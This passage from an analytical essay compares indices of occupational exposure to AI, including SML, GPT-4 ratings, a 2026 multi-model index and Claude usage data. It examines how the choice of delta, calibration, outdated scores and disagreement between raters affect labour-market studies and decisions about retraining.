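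Mouchel and his co-authors did try to check the labels' accuracy. Five people compared 200 pairs of differing labels, one produced when the model was given the evidence and one produced without it. The majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70.1 percent of cases and the other label in 24.3 percent. But the five were authors and members of their research group, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.36. The researchers acknowledge that their method "does not produce ground-truth exposure labels" and doubt that any such labels exist.

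Their own November paper weakens the case further. For each set of scores, it reports the probability that a randomly chosen task that people bring to Claude scores higher than one that they don't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Before any calibration, the figure was 0.813 for models without the extra material and 0.797 for models with it. The material brought occupation scores somewhat closer to observed use, but it mainly lowered scores overall, cutting the number of American workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million.

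After calibration to observed use, court reporters scored 0.21, down from 0.96 in the 2023 ratings, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The new rubric bases each label on the part of the task that takes the most time, which lowers the scores of jobs done live and in person. Septiandri and colleagues, by contrast, counted court reporters among the legal occupations that AI could affect, because of patents on transcription. Neither method can show which result is right, but researchers could find out by timing court reporters with and without transcription software.

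### How much unbuilt software should count

To turn categories into a score, researchers have to decide how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with further software. Mouchel and colleagues write the score of a task as

0 for E0, δ for E2 or E3, and 1 for E1

where δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1. Eloundou and her co-authors used 0.5 for their main measure, and most later studies have followed them. With δ at 0, only what AI can do by itself counts. With δ at 1, software that nobody has written counts as much as software on sale today.

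The following occupations are invented examples. The claims clerk works mostly in an insurer's internal systems, while the event planner writes a lot but spends half their time on site.

| | Time on E1 tasks | Time on E2 tasks | Time on E0 tasks | Score, δ = 0 | Score, δ = 0.5 | Score, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Event planner | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.50 |

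When δ is 0, the planner scores higher than the clerk, and neither is above 0.5, the threshold for counting as exposed. The clerk's score passes the planner's when δ rises above one third, and passes 0.5 when δ rises above 0.4. At a δ of 0.5, the clerk scores well above the planner. Whether a retraining programme for exposed workers would admit the clerk therefore depends on δ, which is not a measure of the clerk's work or of today's AI.

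The same thing happens with real occupations. These are the numbers of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5:

| δ | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | 2026 index | 2026 index, calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

In the first two columns, exposure appears to have more than doubled since 2023 if δ is 0, but to have fallen by a third if δ is 1. The 2023 count is more sensitive to δ because GPT-4 put 41.4 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, while the seven newer models put 12 to 24 percent there. Six of the seven also put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did.

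If the score is meant to describe the present, no data can settle the value of δ, as Mouchel and his co-authors say, because how much unrealized potential should count depends on what the score is for. But a government planning training courses for 2029 could define δ as the chance that the missing software will exist by then. Researchers could estimate that chance by taking tasks that needed extra software in 2023 and finding the share for which firms can now buy it. Different tasks would probably need different values, since developers are more likely to build software for a common task, such as handling insurance claims, than for a rare one. Until someone makes such estimates, it is sensible to report results for several values of δ, as Mouchel and his co-authors do.

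### Calibrating to observed use

Records of what people do with AI offer a way to check ratings against behaviour. In March 2026, Anthropic published Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure in *Labor Market Impacts of AI*. They matched work-related use of Claude to O*NET tasks, covering both conversations and software that firms have connected to Claude. A task's score is

observed exposure = a, if the task has at least 100 recorded uses and a 2023 score of at least 0.5

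observed exposure = 0, otherwise

where a runs from 0.5, if people only use Claude to help them with the task, to 1, if they hand it over completely. Occupation scores weight tasks by the time they take.

Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent of their work, while 30 percent of workers were in occupations with no coverage at all. Anthropic can update the measure whenever it has new records, but outside researchers depend on what it chooses to release. The scores reflect adoption as well as ability. For example, the 2023 ratings put authorizing drug refills in E1, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Pharmacies may use another product, or legal restrictions may prevent them from using a model for this task.

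The condition about the 2023 score makes the measure partly circular. If GPT-4 wrongly put a task in E0 in 2023, the task's observed exposure would still be zero even if people had since brought it to Claude 50,000 times. The measure therefore can't be used to find tasks that the 2023 ratings wrongly ruled out.

For now, the condition removes little observed use. Tasks rated E0 make up about 45 percent of all tasks but only 3 percent of observed Claude use, so the 2023 ratings were broadly right about where people would use language models. But that 3 percent is the evidence most likely to reveal mistakes in the ratings, and it may grow as AI takes on work that looked impossible in 2023. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the ratings, and they could also publish their measure without the condition.

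A fairer test uses only the tasks rated feasible in 2023, because the condition does not affect them. On these tasks, the 2023 ratings were barely better than chance at separating tasks with observed use from tasks without it, scoring 0.543 on the same scale as before. The versions of the new index scored between 0.642 and 0.670. This is some of the best evidence that re-rating with newer models and a newer rubric adds information.

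Mouchel and colleagues also used the Claude data to weight their seven models, choosing the weights that minimized the squared difference between the combined scores and observed exposure. About 92 percent of tasks have an observed exposure of zero, and for those tasks a higher score means a larger error. The procedure therefore favours whichever model gives the lowest scores, whether or not AI could do the work. Qwen3, the most cautious of the seven, received 51 percent of the weight, and two other models received none.

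To limit this effect, the researchers gave less weight to a zero when the seven models rated the task as one AI could do. This is sensible, since a missing record may only mean that people use a different product. But it adds a second circularity, because the models' ratings now affect how much the usage data can correct them.

Calibration raised the correlation with observed exposure across occupations only from 0.662 to 0.686. It lowered average exposure by about a third for the lowest-paid fifth of workers, compared with 15 percent for the highest-paid fifth. Claude's users mostly do office and technical work, so a calibrated score can be low just because few people in an occupation use Claude. Mouchel and his co-authors recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do, and the small gain from calibration supports that advice.

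They also propose a better check, in which people with experience of the occupations label a random sample of the tasks where the old and new ratings disagree. Timing some of those people with and without AI would be better still, because the categories are defined by time saved. A sample of 400 tasks would be enough to estimate the share of correct labels to within about five percentage points, and researchers could repeat the test with each new release.

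## What the scores predict, and what old or disputed scores do to a study

Exposure indices differ on which occupations AI could affect, so a study's result can depend on which index it uses. Steele and Cruz compared SML with six other indices, including their own, and found that the seven do not rank jobs similarly. The only correlation they report is 0.89, between their own index and Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, but both draw on records of what people do with Claude. SML had little in common with any of the other six.

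Two other studies measured the disagreement. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, found that one measure explains on average only 11 percent of the variation in another, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. Some pairs were negatively correlated. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, built a new index of how exposed British jobs are to generative AI. Its correlation with other indices of generative AI exposure was 0.75 to 0.80, but its correlation with SML was only 0.21, and with Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation it was −0.58.

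The indices also differ in how they relate to pay. Steele and Cruz plotted six of them against median salaries, including one by the economist Michael Webb that matches tasks to AI patents.

| Index | What it measures | Link with pay | Two top-scoring occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whether a job lacks obstacles such as creativity, social skill and dexterity | Strongly negative | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters |
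| SML | Whether the work has features that suit machine learning | None | Mechanical drafters, morticians |
| Webb | How far AI patents describe similar work | Positive | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians |
| Felten and colleagues | How closely AI applications relate to the abilities a job needs | Positive, the strongest | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
| Eloundou and colleagues | How much of the job a language model could fully automate | Positive | Telephone operators, telemarketers |
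| Steele and Cruz | What people use Claude and ChatGPT for | Positive | Data warehousing specialists, business intelligence analysts |

Most of these differences follow from what each index measures. Felten's index gives high scores to jobs that need verbal ability, such as law and teaching, and many of those jobs pay well. Frey and Osborne treated creativity and social skill as obstacles to automation, and well-paid jobs often require both. On SML, well-paid office work scores higher for using several types of data but lower for requiring reasoning, planning and explanations of decisions. Steele and Cruz found that SML falls slightly as jobs become more complex, perhaps because the rubric gives lower scores to work in which errors have serious consequences.

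The finding of no link with pay applies to the 2018 scores, whose mean and spread match those Steele and Cruz report. In the 2019 round, scores fell clearly as pay rose. The choice of index, and even of SML round, therefore partly determines whether a study finds that AI threatens mainly low-paid or high-paid workers.

### Job vacancies

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, tested SML and two rivals against nearly all online job vacancies in the United States from 2010 to 2018. They grouped the vacancies into establishments, meaning one firm's vacancies in one local labour market, and calculated

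exposure of an establishment = Σ share of its vacancies in occupation o × score of occupation o

from the vacancies of 2010 to 2012. They then asked whether more exposed establishments increased their hiring of AI specialists by 2016 to 2018. A vacancy counted as an AI vacancy if it asked for skills such as machine learning or image recognition. The researchers left out information technology and professional services, because they wanted to study firms that use AI and not those that sell it.

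The table gives the approximate percentage growth in AI vacancies that goes with one standard deviation more exposure, with standard errors in brackets.

| What the comparison holds constant | Felten's index | Webb's index | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.0 (1.7) | 6.6 (1.1) | 3.8 (1.2) |
| Firm size, area and industry | 9.2 (1.2) | 3.2 (0.8) | −2.2 (1.0) |
| Area and firm | 16.5 (1.9) | 5.9 (1.3) | −3.0 (1.4) |
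| Firm size, area, industry, and share of sales and administrative jobs | 9.8 (1.2) | 0.4 (0.8) | 2.0 (0.9) |
| Area, firm, and share of sales and administrative jobs | 16.9 (1.9) | 1.1 (1.1) | 4.5 (1.3) |

Felten's index predicted AI hiring in every comparison, but the sign of the relationship between SML scores and AI hiring depended on the controls. Sales and administrative occupations have high SML scores, but establishments with many such jobs tended not to hire AI specialists. Once the researchers held the share of these jobs constant, SML predicted AI hiring again, and better than Webb's index did. They still emphasized the other two indices more because the SML results were less stable.

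This is a demanding test of SML, and it is unfair in one respect because an insurer can buy software that handles claims without hiring anyone who knows how to build it. The work may therefore change without any AI vacancies. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe SML as more forward-looking than the other two, since it includes tasks that machine learning could not yet do but soon could, and they expected it to explain less of what firms did before 2018.

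SML more consistently predicted changes in the skills that employers wanted from everyone else. The researchers counted how often each skill appeared per vacancy and added up the declines. In every comparison, an SML score one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra decline of 0.26 to 0.53, against an average decline of 4.7. Higher SML was also associated with more demand for new skills, but not when the researchers compared establishments of the same firm.

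Establishments with high scores on Felten's index reduced their overall hiring, but those with high SML scores did not. The researchers found no effect of AI exposure on employment at the level of whole occupations or industries. Their data end four years before ChatGPT, so these findings are weak evidence about today's systems.

### Unemployment and employment

An occupation can grow even while many of its workers lose their jobs, because firms may replace them with people who have different skills. Frank and colleagues therefore measured unemployment risk directly, from monthly records of who received unemployment benefits in each US state between 2010 and 2020:

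unemployment risk = benefit recipients / (benefit recipients + employed workers)

They calculated this risk for each broad occupation group, state and month. In Nebraska, the risk for computer and mathematical occupations rose and fell with their share of employment (a correlation of 0.86), so employment figures alone would have been misleading.

No single index predicted unemployment risk well in the preprint *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023). The best one explained 10.7 percent of the variation, and the median for the most recent group of indices, which includes SML, was 2.7 percent. Combining about a dozen scores worked much better. Education, skill requirements, state and time explained 57.9 percent of the variation, and adding the scores raised this to 76.2 percent.

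Frank and colleagues infer that the indices capture different aspects of exposure and that automation affects unemployment, but their results could also arise because the records distinguish only about 22 occupation groups. The scores probably differ much more between groups than between states within a group. With a dozen such scores, a regression can come close to giving each group its own average risk, whether or not the scores have anything to do with AI. The researchers tested the predictions on data they had left out of the fitting, but this would not rule out the problem unless they left out whole occupation groups.

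SML was again the better predictor, this time of changes in skills. Across about 700 occupations, higher SML scores predicted greater change in the skills that O*NET lists, whereas higher scores on Felten's index predicted less. Among sales workers, higher SML scores went with higher unemployment risk. Together with the results on vacancies, these findings fit the view that machine learning changes jobs more often than it eliminates them, although neither study shows that machine learning caused the changes.

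Some users of SML misdescribe who gave the ratings, which may lead readers to trust the scores for the wrong reason. Frank and colleagues list SML as a survey of machine-learning experts, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the raters as workers familiar with the tasks. Most ratings came from crowd workers, who did not have to be machine-learning experts or familiar with the tasks.

Studies of employment since ChatGPT mostly use newer indices, and they disagree about what caused the changes they find. Steele and Cruz summarize a study of US payrolls by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment fell by up to 13 percent among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler instead attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do remotely tend to be jobs that generative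 AI can do (a correlation of 0.7 in Lambert and Schindler's data). Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) tracks how unemployment risk varied with exposure in each quarter. It reports that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release, which is the main reason for caution about blaming ChatGPT.

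A model of occupational mobility also uses SML scores. It reduces demand more in occupations with higher scores, then simulates how displaced workers look for jobs in related occupations. This helps in studying how a shock spreads, since, as Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, an occupation closely connected to badly affected ones may be affected more than its own exposure implies. But the unemployment the simulation produces is not evidence that the scores are correct, because the simulation assumes they are.

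### What random error does to a regression

Weak results can come from a noisy score as well as from a weak effect. Suppose that an occupation's measured score, S, is its true exposure, T, plus a random error that has nothing to do with anything else in the study. A regression on the measured score then gives, on average,

estimated slope = true slope × λ, where λ = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of the error)

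Economists call this attenuation, and λ is the reliability of the score. In the earlier example of partly related errors, an occupation's SML score had an error of about 0.04, and the standard deviation between occupations was 0.11, so λ is 1 − 0.04²/0.11², or 0.87. If one more standard deviation of exposure truly reduced employment by 4 percent, the regression estimate would be a reduction of about 3.5 percent.

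Controls make the problem worse. If education, pay and other controls explain a share R² of the variation in the scores, the reliability of what is left falls to

(λ − R²) / (1 − R²)

When the controls explain 60 percent of the variation in the scores (an R² of 0.60), the reliability of the remaining variation is about two thirds, down from 0.87, and the estimated effect falls to 2.7 percent. The controls remove real differences between occupations but leave the random error. A study that adds controls until the effect of AI disappears may therefore have removed most of what the score measured accurately.

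But random error of this size cannot explain why the indices disagree. If two indices measure the same thing and have reliabilities λ₁ and λ₂, their correlation should be √(λ₁ × λ₂). Henseke and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.96 for the average of their raters, so the expected correlation with SML would be about 0.91. The actual correlation is 0.21, so the two indices either measure different things or have errors that are not random.

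### Errors that follow pay

An old score is likely to have errors of the second kind. Since 2017, AI has improved greatly at analysis, writing and programming, so SML probably understates the exposure of well-paid jobs more than that of badly paid ones. To see what this does, express the old score, S, and pay, W, in standard deviations from their means, and suppose that

true exposure today = S + δ × W

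where δ (delta) is how much more the exposure of well-paid jobs has grown. If one unit of true exposure changes employment by β, a regression on the old score alone gives

estimated slope = β × (1 + δ × r)

where r is the correlation between the old score and pay. The table shows the result when the true effect is a 4 percent fall in employment. The values of δ are invented, and the correlations are those for the two rounds of SML.

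| Growth in exposure of well-paid jobs | 2018 scores (r = −0.14) | 2019 scores (r = −0.52) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | −4.0% | −4.0% |
| δ = 1 | −3.4% | −1.9% |
| δ = 2.5 | −2.6% | +1.2% |

In the last cell, AI reduces employment but appears to increase it, because the occupations that the old score calls exposed are mostly low-paid ones that now avoid the largest job losses. Random error alone would shrink the estimate towards zero but would not reverse it. Collecting data on more workers would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

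Adding pay as a control recovers the 4 percent for the old score. But the rest of AI's effect then appears as an effect of pay, and the researcher would conclude that well-paid jobs were declining for some reason other than AI. Other changes, such as a fall in demand for office workers after a boom, may also affect well-paid jobs in the same years. Only a score that measures current exposure has a chance of separating their effects from AI's.

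Education causes the same problem if exposure has grown more in jobs that require a degree. But if AI's progress had raised every occupation's exposure equally, the old score would still give the right slope.

### Scores from the wrong year

Researchers often apply a score to years before it existed. Acemoglu and colleagues measured each establishment's mix of occupations at the start of their period, so that later hiring could not affect it, but the SML scores they applied to this mix date from 2018 or later. Frank and colleagues used every score for the whole period from 2010 to 2020, regardless of when it came out.

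This is reasonable for describing the past, but it does not test a forecast. Raters in 2018 knew which kinds of work machine learning had already entered, which could make their scores fit the preceding years too well. The scores could also fit those years too poorly. If firms automated a task in 2014 and O*NET then dropped it from the occupation's description, a rater in 2018 would never see it, and the occupation would look less exposed than it had been. A simple check is to compare how well the score predicts outcomes in the years before and after its publication.

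Language models used as raters may also be influenced by hindsight, because newer ones are trained on text about how people use AI. Henseke and colleagues tested for this by comparing successive models from the same company to see whether the newer one gave higher ratings to tasks that people often bring to Claude, after allowing for the older model's rating. It did in one of six comparisons, between two versions of Google's Gemini. The higher ratings may have come from training data about AI use or from a better understanding of the tasks.

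Using scores that are too old is just as common. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) combined the August 2026 release of O*NET with GPT-4's exposure ratings from 2023, Felten's index from 2021 and pay data from May 2021. It tested whether AI exposure is higher in jobs with unpleasant conditions, such as hazards, outdoor work and repetitive movements. Across 754 occupations, both exposure measures were lower in such jobs.

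The age of the scores probably matters little for that result, since language models still cannot do much of a roofer's work. It matters more for Yu's next estimates, which allow for physical demands, required preparation and pay. In those estimates, the link with the 2023 ratings was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the link with Felten's index remained. They depend on smaller differences between similar occupations, which three years of progress could easily have changed.

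Old scores are useful for comparison. When many studies use the same one, readers don't have to wonder whether results differ because the indexes do. A study of current conditions can keep that benefit by reporting results for both an old score and a new one.

### Nine raters instead of one

Researchers usually treat an exposure score as a fact, so their standard errors reflect the sample of workers or firms but leave out any doubt about the score. Henseke and colleagues accounted for some of that doubt. They used the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers say how important various activities are in their jobs. Nine language models from three companies then estimated how likely it was that generative AI could cut the time needed for an activity by at least a quarter. They did this for 44 activities in each of 25 occupation groups, or 1,100 combinations.

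The nine models ranked jobs in much the same order, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models, but the level of their scores differed widely. One model gave less than 0.1 percent of British jobs a score above 0.5, while another gave 38 percent a score that high. The researchers therefore used only each job's rank in the rest of their analysis.

They ran every regression nine times, once with each model's ratings, and reported the range of results. To get a single standard error, they borrowed a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data:

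total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/m) × variance of the m estimates

Here m is nine. They find that workers whose jobs are one interquartile range higher in exposure (roughly the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile) are 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI software. The standard error is √(2.7² + 2.0²), or 3.4 points, which combines 2.7 points from sampling with 2.0 from disagreement between raters. A study with one rater would typically have reported a standard error of about 2.7.

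The choice of rater matters more for some questions than for others. Between 2022 and the period from 2023 to early 2026, hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2 percent relative to pay in less exposed ones. The estimate was similar whichever of the nine raters' scores were used, and disagreement among raters made up less than 5 percent of the total variance. But the pay gap had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, so the researchers do not attribute the fall to AI.

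The results for job adverts were much less stable. New adverts also fell in more exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of the nine raters' scores were used. But exposure correlated at 0.82 with how many people in an occupation work from home. When the researchers allowed for remote work, adverts showed a significant increase using seven raters' scores and a small decrease using the other two. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero, and disagreement between raters made up 98 percent of the variance. Anyone who used just one of these models could have published a confident finding that scores from another would have contradicted.

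The formula for controls helps to explain this. Remote work accounts for 0.82², or 67 percent, of the variation in exposure. Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of a single rater at 0.75. After allowing for remote work, that would fall to (0.75 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or 0.24. The average of all nine raters has a reliability of 0.96, which would fall to 0.88. These reliabilities are for ratings of activities, not whole occupations, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

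The method can't detect a misconception that all nine models share, and the nine are not a random sample of possible raters, but it is clearly better than ignoring the disagreement. Anyone with the raw SML ratings could do something similar by drawing a random set of crowd workers for each activity, recalculating the scores and rerunning the regression. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the results would show how much a conclusion depends on which workers answered.

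### Why fixed scores miss progress in AI

Henseke and colleagues also found that the average British worker's exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023/24. They applied the same ratings to both years, so the rise could come only from changes in people's work, not from progress in AI.

Average exposure is

Σ share of workers in occupation o × average exposure in occupation o

and it can rise because more people work in exposed occupations or because the work within occupations becomes more exposed. Suppose that half of all workers are in an occupation at the 30th percentile and half in one at the 70th. The average is 50. If a tenth of the workforce moves from the first occupation to the second, the average rises to 54, even if neither the work nor the technology changes.

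In Britain, 99.6 percent of the rise came from this kind of movement between occupations. Occupations that already ranked high in 2017 tended to grow, and workers in a given occupation did not report a more exposed mix of activities than before. Their work may still have changed, because the survey asks about general activities such as writing long documents. Someone who now drafts those documents with ChatGPT could give the same answers as in 2017.

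The calculation does not account for progress in AI. The ratings come from language models released between 2024 and 2026, so the 2017 figure describes how exposed people's jobs were to a technology that did not yet exist. SML has the same limitation in reverse. Applying the 2018 scores to the 2026 workforce would show whether people had moved into work that suited the machine learning of 2018.

Measuring progress requires two sets of ratings, one for each year's technology, applied to the same workforce. Ranks can't show progress, because the average rank stays the same however much AI improves. The levels of the scores would have to be comparable between years, and the nine raters agreed least about levels.

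### Which uses can tolerate an old score

An old score may be the right one for historical work. SML suits a study of how firms adopted machine learning between 2015 and 2019 better than an index from 2026, which would rate jobs using abilities that software lacked in 2015, such as writing computer code. The results on vacancies are a good reason to try a second index from the same period and to check whether sales and clerical jobs drive the findings.

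Old scores can also be good enough for comparing very different kinds of work. Steele and Cruz averaged several indices for six broad types of job, such as practical, artistic and social ones. Leaving out Frey and Osborne's index did not change the averages dramatically, and leaving out SML as well widened the gap between practical work and the rest only slightly. Practical work had the lowest average exposure throughout.

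Career advice is more demanding, because it concerns particular jobs and the years ahead. Steele and Cruz include SML in the five-index average that they offer to students and career counsellors. They first convert each index to standard deviations so that all five count equally. The conversion greatly magnifies small differences in SML, whose standard deviation is only 0.11. Morticians score about 3.9 against a mean of 3.46, which is four standard deviations above average. This adds 0.8 to their five-index average, and the other four indices would have to average one standard deviation below the mean to cancel it. A student interested in funeral work would get advice that depends heavily on what a few crowd workers thought about it in 2018.

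Averaging several indices is a sensible response to uncertainty when they measure the same thing with different errors. It works less well when one of them describes an earlier technology, as SML does. A counsellor would do better to leave SML out, show the range of the current indices for the job, and look at which of its tasks they score differently.

Old or disputed scores matter most in decisions about who gets support, because these usually need a cut-off. If a government offered retraining to everyone whose job scored above 0.5, the nine-rater study implies that the offer could cover almost nobody or more than a third of the workforce, depending on which language model produced the scores. Offering places to a fixed share of workers, starting with the most exposed, avoids that problem, but an old ranking could still send the places to the wrong occupations. Monthly benefit records like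 those that Frank and colleagues collected would indicate more directly who is losing work now, whatever the cause.
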